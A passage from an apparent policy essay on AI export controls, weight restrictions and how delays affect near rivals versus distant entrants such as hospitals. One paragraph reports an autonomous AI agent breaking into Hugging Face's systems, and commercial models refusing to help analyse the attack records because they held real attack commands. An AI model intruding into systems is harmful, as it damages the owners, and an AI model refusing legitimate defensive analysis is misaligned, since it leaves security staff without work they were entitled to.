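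Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) draws a different lesson. It predicts that followers will get round any single control, so it proposes layering limits on training compute, on what users can ask powerful models to do, and on who can reach them through the cloud. The worked example supports layering, since restricting know-how became useful only after weights were restricted. But it also shows that another layer can add no delay, as when know-how is delayed from nine months to 15 but training chips already take 18.

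The harm chip controls do to sales is easier to see than any harm to research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. It also cites a 2024 study of thirty companies, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that found no harm to their innovation. Because that study predates the $8 billion loss, it can't show whether losses that large would eventually reduce research.

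Even an effective restriction may last only as long as Washington is willing to risk Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that automatically extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith, so a listed company can again buy through a subsidiary that the list doesn't name. Beijing can make strong threats because the United States depends on China for rare earth minerals.

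China's limits give similarly mixed results. Requiring approval for American investment in Moonshot or ByteDance does little to keep know-how from American laboratories, which are ahead of both companies and can read their papers. Stopping engineers from leaving the country restricts something scarcer and is easier to enforce, but it hurts China if researchers abroad then decide not to come home. China could fairly easily enforce export controls on its companies' unpublished weights, but those companies would lose some of their foreign users.

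### Near rivals and distant entrants

DeepSeek and Moonshot are near rivals, with the money and skilled staff to build a strong model themselves. A criminal group, or a small country without an AI laboratory, is a distant entrant that may have no realistic way to get one except by copying.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a distant entrant needs five years to acquire the know-how to build a model, but can get weights in eight months and the chips to run them in six. *T* is eight months, the same as for the follower in the worked example. Delaying the weights by a year raises *T* to 20 months, because the entrant has no faster route to switch to. The restriction gains the full 12 months, three times as much as against the near rival. Limits on investment or on hiring frontier researchers gain nothing, since the entrant wasn't going to build a model anyway.

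Commey gives a formula for the same difference when waiting times are random. The chance that somebody still has no substitute after a certain time is

e^(−time ÷ average wait)

A near rival that would take six months on average to find a substitute for a private model has a 14 per cent chance of still lacking one after a year. For an entrant that would take five years on average, the chance is 82 per cent. Keeping the model private for a year is therefore much more likely to make a difference to the entrant.

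Commey's main concern is that people who defend computer systems may also be distant entrants. A hospital can't steal weights or run thousands of false accounts, so withholding a model may delay its security staff more than a hostile government. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis by running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Commey doesn't conclude that publishing weights is always better. Publishing them also helps casual attackers, who are less likely than a government to find a substitute.

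Publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone its capabilities. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which is few for a government but too many for most small groups. Limits on chips can therefore slow an entrant far behind the frontier even after the weights are public, until someone produces a smaller model with the same abilities.

The cost barrier weakens as methods improve. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), when a given level of performance takes less compute, more people can afford to reach it (the access effect), and those with the most compute can use the same improvement to go further (the performance effect). A leader can therefore stay ahead of its near rivals even as distant entrants become able to afford a dangerous ability that only the leader once had.

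Washington and Beijing might both want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this to keeping nuclear material from terrorists, and proposes that states secure AI chips, sensitive research and model weights even while they compete with each other. The United States could not do this alone, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing models with the most dangerous abilities, and it would want some assurance that American companies would do the same.
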